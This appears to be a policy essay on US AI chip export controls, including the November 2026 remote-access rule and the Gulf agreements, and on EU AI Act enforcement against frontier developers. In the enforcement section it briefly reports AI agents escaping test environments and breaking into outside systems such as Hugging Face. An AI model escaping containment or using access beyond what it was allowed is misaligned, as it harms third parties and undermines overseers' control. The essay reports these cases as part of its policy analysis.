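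But denying a developer chips uses up leverage. The sender then has little left to threaten it with, and the developer has a strong reason to find chips elsewhere. Under conditional access, the developer keeps buying. Because developers want each new generation of chips, the sender can check how the buyer has behaved every year or two. The sender also learns who has large amounts of computing power from the reports it demands.

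Conditional access has its own weakness because chips keep working after the buyer breaks its promise. The sender can withhold only future shipments, repairs and software, so a buyer that already has most of the chips it needs loses little by cheating. A supplier also loses money whenever it punishes a breach, and so does a government that takes a share of the revenue.

US licensing allows both approaches. Officials may review an application with a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban with rare exceptions. They may instead review it case by case, which leaves room for bargaining, or with a presumption of approval. US policy on AI chips has moved back and forth between these review standards since 2022.

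### From the 2022 ban to licensed sales

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. BIS closed that gap a year later. It replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, which is a chip's processing performance relative to its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". It set no conditions that Chinese developers could meet to regain access to the chips.

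The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to conditional access worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. Close allies would have had almost free access to American chips, and countries under an arms embargo would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would have had national caps. A company from one of these countries could have applied for a certificate that allowed more than six times as much computing power as its country's cap.

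The conditions for earning this large reward mainly concerned security and geopolitical alignment, though its stated purpose sounded like safety. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule would give chips to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". To earn the certificate, a company mainly had to improve its export compliance and reconsider its business with embargoed countries, which it could have done without testing any model for dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how many companies would have tried to meet these conditions, because BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out two days before they had to start complying.

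The Trump administration then moved towards allowing chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits. It calculates far more slowly than the company's best chips, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

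In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, between six and seven times the H20's. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* connects the easier review to a 25% tariff that the government collects when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

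Exporters must also prove that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, but only to confirm their technical specifications. None of these conditions concerns how a Chinese buyer develops or tests AI, and the quarter of the price that Washington collects would not reduce any danger from a model trained on H200s.

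The reversals also made later threats harder to believe. After the US government stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July, Chinese developers could reasonably expect the next refusal to be temporary. They also had a reason to keep looking for other suppliers even while they could buy from Nvidia, because the government could withdraw permission again.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

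Throughout this period Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These estimates are rough because they depend on private contracts and on smuggled chips that nobody can count.

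In May 2026 BIS clarified that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to Europe or Southeast Asia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) traces this requirement to rules older than the AI Diffusion Rule. But under the same guidance (BIS, 2026), bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using their chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed American permission to own a large cluster, but it was much less clear whether the subsidiary could rent one from a local company.

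The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses renting directly. Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

In a hypothetical case, a data centre in Poland rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese internet company and wants to buy more from a server maker. Before selling them, the server maker has to find out who the data centre's customers are. The Irish subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries that the rule treats this way, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. According to Holland & Knight's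 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble extends the requirement to any customer, wherever it is from, that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, so using an intermediary from another country would not necessarily avoid it.

#### Twelve million units of processing performance

The server maker then has to work out how much computing power the Chinese company receives. It needs a licence if the amount exceeds 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros. The arithmetic is

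989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Irish subsidiary's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million, so the Polish data centre is over the limit.

News reports converted the threshold into different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures are right because they refer to different chips. A limit of 330 implies about 36,000 TPP per chip, which matches Nvidia's newer B200. As chips improve, a customer reaches the threshold with fewer of them.

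In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, in about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. A cluster of 760 H100s provides that many chip-hours in about five months. The most advanced models of 2026 need far more, so the threshold is better suited to slowing frontier training than to stopping the development of capable models.

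The data centre cannot get around the limit by splitting its chips between two buildings and running them as a single pool. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network.

#### Presumed knowledge and later changes of use

The server maker needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre over the threshold. Such a rule would normally give a supplier a reason to ask few questions. To remove that reason, BIS requires the supplier to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and to be able to produce them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this a red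 flag that an exporter has to resolve before shipping anything.

American suppliers therefore have to police foreign data centres for the US government. They have an effective threat, because a data centre that keeps its customer list secret may get no more chips.

If the server maker applies, BIS reviews the application case by case. A Chinese company may have a better chance of renting a powerful chip than of buying it. Katten notes that direct sales still face a presumption of denial, except under the route for H200-class chips.

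The licence requirement also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese customer, BIS counts the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres operated by American companies are not exempt. The main exception is for computing that only runs "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. This exception is uncertain, because Katten found a statement in the preamble that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

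#### The five countries and the UAE

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, the chips and their processing performance.

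This part comes closer to conditional access, although the condition applies to governments. BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. It may also punish countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and placement on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, among the possible penalties.

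Singapore first responded to the new US rules on AI chip exports by saying it was studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This is the kind of behaviour Washington wanted, but the timing leaves it unclear whether Malaysia acted because of American pressure, in anticipation of the rules, or for domestic reasons.

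The UAE received better terms. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval and that buyers on an approved list need no licence. The exemption covers only the rule on destinations, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi that rents computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers still comes under the data centre control.

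#### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already serving companies from the listed countries above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which threaten their next chip purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator expects to earn $30 million from its Chinese customers over the next few years and $200 million from chips it has not yet bought. It should drop the Chinese customers if it thinks keeping them carries more than a 15% chance of losing access to those chips. An operator with no plans to expand can ignore the threat more easily. Legal 500 adds that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies in time and receives no licence.

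The operator's estimate of *p* depends partly on politics in Washington. Stan reports that BIS took the unusual step of announcing that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule and directed the work. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes a dispute in which the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to protect relations with Beijing. BIS may not enforce the rule strictly if it did not want the rule, and Trump, who meets Xi Jinping several times a year, may give it up in a deal with China.

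#### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about whether BIS may regulate renting out computing power at all. Export law covers goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any of these to the user. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud access, so critics have good reason to say that it did not already have that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

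BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because it sees itself as regulating both chips and how people use them. Its regulations already define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so it has a decent argument that a transfer occurs when a data centre switches its chips from European to Chinese customers. The argument is weaker when the data centre served the same Chinese customers before the rule, since nothing has changed. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift. This unclear legal basis may be why BIS threatens operators that already had Chinese customers with the loss of future chips instead of a fine.

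BIS also asserts that an older licence requirement always covered shipments made on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers such claims significant but contestable. They also damage the government's leverage. An operator that relied on the older cloud advice now learns that it may have been breaking the law, so other operators have less reason to believe that following BIS's advice will keep them safe.

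BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for comments. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the exceptions.

### What the Gulf agreements asked for

The best-known attempt to trade AI chips for promises began in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links with Chinese firms had worried American officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out in consultation with both governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and use Microsoft's cloud, and both companies made general commitments on security and responsible AI.

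Microsoft was the first to check whether G42 kept its promises. It told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on UAE courts. This is a clearer penalty than most AI agreements contain. But Microsoft was also G42's investor and supplier, and would have lost money by declaring a serious breach. The US government had separate and stronger leverage, because Microsoft needed export licences to send advanced chips to the UAE.

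The US and UAE governments made their own deal in May 2025, which included plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The central exchange, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, was that the UAE government and certain companies would receive advanced chips if the UAE kept its commitment to make matching investments in US AI infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance was more than a hundred times the number of Blackwell-class chips that would later trigger a licence requirement for renting to a Chinese company.

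A BIS rule of July 2026 allowed UAE government agencies and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies the change by citing the country's military partnership with the United States, its investments there and its own export controls. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

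The two Emirati companies have approval for 270 days. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep it. BIS would then consider national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's ability to follow export rules and its record of doing so. A company that misses the April deadline is not automatically banned, and its application may well succeed. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to watch for diversion.

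The conditions in these deals, and in the sales to China, concern quite different things.

| Condition | Arrangement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Chinese equipment | Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Geopolitical alignment, partly security |
| Follow general commitments on responsible AI | Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Model safety, in loose terms |
| Invest in American AI infrastructure | US and UAE, 2025 | Money |
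| Meet security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain, 2025 | Physical security and diversion |
| Pay 25% of revenue | H200 sales to China, 2026 | Money |
| Become US companies or reapply | G42 and Core42, 2026 | Ownership |
| Get a licence before renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Data centres worldwide, 2026 | Geopolitical alignment |

Only the commitments on responsible AI concern how anyone develops or uses a model, and they are much less specific than the rest. G42 could meet the 2025 and 2026 conditions and still release a dangerous model without testing it.

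The G42 case shows that conditional access can change a company's conduct. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted a large role for an American company, which it probably would not have done without the prospect of American chips. But G42 was easy to influence because it needed the chips badly, its government wanted closer ties with Washington, and the United States could offer military cooperation as well as technology. The same offer would have much less influence on a Chinese developer, which could not cut its ties with China.

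### Whether chip controls make AI safer

The case for chip controls is that they reach developers that no safety law covers, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and few companies can supply them. If the controls keep the number of frontier developers small, fewer companies and governments have to agree on safety rules. They may also give the leading developers enough of an advantage to spend extra months on testing without falling behind.

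The controls also produce information that a safety regime would need. Because of the November rule, data centres have to know who rents large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers, and exporters have to report shipments to American-owned sites in five countries. A regulator that wanted to find every training run above a certain size could start with these records, which would be as useful for a rule on testing as for a rule on Chinese customers. This seems the most convincing argument for the controls, because it does not depend on China falling behind or on American companies using their lead well.

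The hope that a lead will give developers extra time for testing is weaker, because nobody has required them to use it that way. When BIS loosened the H200 controls in January 2026, it cited the need to ensure "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". A government that values the lead for its own sake will probably want developers to extend it. The Gulf agreements also add to the world's supply of computing power for AI without requiring the buyers to test what they build.

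Denying a developer chips can also reduce its safety testing, because it has to choose between training its next model and testing its current one, and competition pushes it towards training. The controls do little about models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public.

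Chip controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and warned of measures to protect Chinese interests. Beijing might object to any American condition, but four years of chip controls have given it special reason to suspect that a proposal for safety inspections is another way to hold it back. Supporters of the controls can answer that they give the United States something to offer in return for inspections. So far, Washington has accepted money for loosening the controls and has not asked for safeguards.

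On this evidence, the controls may gain time and help the US government see who has computing power, but they have not yet made anyone adopt a safety measure. BIS could try to bring this about without a new law. Legal 500 notes that the agency has not explained which factors it will consider when it reviews data centre licences case by case. BIS could ask applicants whether the customer's most capable models have passed outside testing, and give the answer some weight in its decision.

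## Making market access depend on safety rules

A jurisdiction that makes no advanced chips and trains few frontier models can still set terms for anyone who wants to sell models there. The European Union does this through the AI Act, which applies to models on the EU market wherever their developers trained them. A foreign company can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, so the EU has leverage over it only if staying out would cost more than complying.

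The EU gains further influence when a company that complies in Europe does the same everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She distinguishes between a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily follow European rules in other countries, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. AI safety depends heavily on the de facto effect, because someone can attack European computers with a model that runs on another continent.

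### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread through markets under five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The targets of those rules must be unable to move away, and companies must find it unprofitable to make regional versions of their product.

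The EU's market of about 450 million fairly wealthy people gives it less leverage over AI developers than over carmakers as long as chips are scarce. A carmaker that leaves Europe loses sales it cannot easily replace, but a developer without enough computing power to serve all its customers could sell the freed capacity in America or Asia.

Enforcing safety rules takes both legal powers and people who understand the technology. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. With these people, the office can question developers closely about their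 tests, but it probably can't repeat the tests on every leading model.

Strictness matters because a company that wants a single worldwide product designs it for the strictest large market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report comparing American and international rules for frontier AI, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. Illinois is stricter on one point, because it requires outside evaluation and the text of the EU AI Act does not.

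The EU also meets the condition that developers can't escape its rules by moving, at least for products on sale. A developer that moves a training cluster from France to Texas must still follow EU rules to sell to European customers. The condition isn't met for anything a developer does with a model before selling it, or without ever selling it.

### Whether developers can make a separate version for Europe

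Divisibility is the hardest condition to judge for AI. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the cost of a separate version depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge. If a European rule affects training itself, the developer would have to train two models. If the rule affects only a filter or a label, the developer can add it for Europe alone at little cost.

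| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Changing the training data or method | Only by training a second model, at great cost |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Yes, but it saves nothing if the same model is on sale elsewhere |
| Protecting a model's parameters against theft | Hardly, because a thief can take any copy |
| Filtering answers or labelling AI content | Yes, cheaply |
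| Reporting incidents to a regulator | Yes, cheaply |
| Delaying release until testing is complete | Yes, by releasing the model elsewhere first |

Privacy disputes have shown that developers can easily treat Europe separately from other markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. To regain access to the Italian market, OpenAI added an age check only for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. It restored the service about four weeks after blocking it. In May that year Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries but kept it out of the EU until July.

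The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security and weakest for release dates. A developer that tests a model to comply with EU rules has the results wherever it operates, but it can still release the model outside the EU regardless of what they show.

There is some sign of a de jure effect too. CSIS finds that American and international rules increasingly share the same core requirements for developers, which are to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. But several leading companies had published such frameworks before the EU detailed its requirements, so American states may have copied the companies instead. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies, which seems more accurate than crediting the EU.

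### The duties and the Commission's powers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

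The developer must reduce these risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also guard against theft, with security measures that cover both the model and the physical infrastructure.

Developers who publish a model's parameters still have these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Act lets developers release a model without prior approval as soon as they believe they comply, and the Commission has to catch any breach afterwards.

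The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, order the developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate regulation of August 2026 sets out how developers must give the Commission technical access and how it selects independent experts to help. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints against its developer, which gives the AI Office a source of information other than the frontier developers.

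### The value of the maximum fine

A developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits cross where 3% of turnover equals €15 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

For companies with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which would be 30% of turnover for a company with €50 million a year. Above that threshold, the maximum is 3% of turnover.

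Suppose a large developer had a turnover of €40 billion last year, including €8 billion from the EU. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or 15% of its EU revenue for the year. If the developer keeps a quarter of that revenue as profit, the fine would equal just over seven months of its EU profit.

More generally, the maximum fine as a share of European revenue is 3% divided by Europe's share of the company's turnover. A developer that makes 10% of its sales in Europe could lose 30% of a year's European revenue, and one that makes 3% there could lose all of it. The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to European revenue, for the companies that would lose the smallest share of their sales by leaving.

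For the developer in the example, a 5% chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of €60 million, which is enough to justify running tests that cost €20 million. If holding back a new model for two months cost €500 million in sales, the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed about 42% to justify the delay. The fine is even less of a deterrent for a fast-growing company, because one whose turnover has doubled since the previous financial year faces a maximum of only 1.5% of its current turnover.

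Restricting a model is the stronger threat, since it could cost this developer up to €2 billion in profit a year. But a restriction would also take the model away from European businesses, many of which would object, so developers can reasonably expect the Commission to use fines first.

### How the Code of Practice encourages compliance

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which tests are enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, test models before release (usually with outside evaluators), and report the results to the AI Office. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. ASIS International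 describes security measures such as multi-factor authentication and limits on who can access the model.

Companies must comply with the law behind the Code whether or not they sign it. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses has to prove that its own methods are good enough. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It also promised to cooperate with signatories that had not fully implemented the Code in the first year. The EU was offering developers legal certainty while giving up very little itself.

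Most of the large Western developers accepted the offer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both companies must still comply with the Act.

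Whether a company signed the Code could matter in a dispute. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models. CSIS's reading of the Act does not support that, so the requirement seems to come mainly from the Code. The Commission can hold OpenAI to the Code because it signed, but Meta, which did not, could argue that its internal tests satisfy the law.

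The Code's effect on signatories' behaviour is harder to judge, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks and ran many such tests before it existed. The clearest additions are the reports they must send to the AI Office, which contain information that companies used to share at their own discretion.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives a slightly later date and describes two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models were asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on sale. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data were asked about the missing summaries and about copyright. Borak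 (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and warns that a model developer that ignores one risks the full fine. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, companies may decline to answer a simple request. The title leaves some room to argue that answering is optional, but Mondaq's reading fits the article on fines for model developers better, and a developer that ignored a request would be taking a large risk.

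Recent incidents made the safety questions more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. This is modest evidence that the reporting duty works, since the companies reported the incidents before the Commission could fine anyone.

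The reports gave the Commission incomplete information. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

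By late November, the Commission had publicly only asked questions. Campaigners want it to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". She is probably right that developers are watching, but a slow start is normal. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is more worrying that the Commission still depends on companies to tell it what happened.

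### Staying out of the European market

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. A threat to leave entirely is hard to believe as long as a company makes good money in Europe, but even an empty threat may influence lawmakers while they can still change the law's text.

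Withholding a single product costs a company less than leaving the EU market, and companies have done it. In 2024 Meta kept models that work with images out of Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and wrote the exclusion into their licence. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhone users, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. These cases show that a company can test whether the EU will stick to its rules by withholding one product at a time, but the disputes were about data protection and competition, so they don't show that safety testing drives products away.

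Withholding a model from the European market also defeats much of the purpose of a safety rule. People elsewhere can still use the model to attack Europeans, and the developer has no duty under the Act to test it. Withdrawal protects the public from local dangers, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does much less to protect them from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The Act is even harder to apply to models that a developer uses only internally, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests involved in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act's preamble supports her by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject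 to the relevant duties. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although a company that meant to keep its test isolated will deny that it was running one. The Commission's case should be stronger for models that were already on sale when the tests took place. Courts have not settled the question, and a ruling for the companies would leave the EU with little authority over the period when developers know least about what a model can do.

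The problem had already appeared in the spring, when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it was good at finding software flaws. In May officials were still trying to arrange voluntary access to the newest models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they were making better progress with OpenAI than with Anthropic. The Commission has since gained the power to demand access for evaluation. The Act still does not cover military uses.

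### American pressure and the postponed duties

The US government can retaliate against the EU for enforcing its digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In December, after the EU fined X, Washington denied a visa to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

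These threats targeted digital taxes, online speech and competition law, not AI safety rules specifically. But a developer deciding whether to comply with AI safety rules will ask if the Commission would risk a trade dispute to punish it. The Google fine suggests it might, although the Commission had years of experience in competition cases and will be less sure of itself on AI.

Market access gives the EU leverage only over companies that are free to sell there, and Washington can stop a model from reaching Europe, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

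The EU has weakened its position by moving deadlines. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and to slow preparation by national authorities. The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change. Even so, companies that had prepared early gained little from doing so, and others learned that waiting can be to their advantage.

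The same package added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The EU acts faster when the harm is visible and no company wants to defend the product. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on 2 December, the day the ban took effect.

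### Whether smaller states can do the same

Most countries have neither frontier developers nor a market like Europe's. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call them deployer states, because their businesses adapt and use models that others built. They argue that these states have more power than they seem to. Local courts have jurisdiction over a hospital or bank that uses AI, and the companies that adapt models for such customers are mostly too small to intimidate a regulator. Companies that follow the rules also have a reason to report competitors that don't.

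This is convincing for harms that arise from how someone uses a model, such as discrimination in lending. It does little about a model that escapes from a test or helps design a weapon, because a local bank cannot fix either problem. Hacker and colleagues accept this limit and concede that only a handful of states can enforce their rules on foreign developers. They propose that the others cooperate through international standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, and a company that follows the relevant standards can be presumed to comply with the AI Act, so a coalition of small states could shape what European law requires of American developers.

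Standards were late even for the EU, which was among the reasons for the Omnibus delay and counts against relying on them. States that cannot send experts to write the drafts also have less influence than one vote per country suggests.

A coalition of countries could gain leverage over a developer by setting terms for sale directly. In a hypothetical example, meeting a common testing rule costs the developer €100 million however many countries adopt it, and each country is worth €20 million in profit. A country that acts alone will lose the product. Six together are worth €120 million, so the developer complies. But if the developer persuades two of them to drop the rule in return for immediate access, the remaining four are worth only €80 million, and it can forgo those markets. Each member therefore has to trust the others to refuse such offers.

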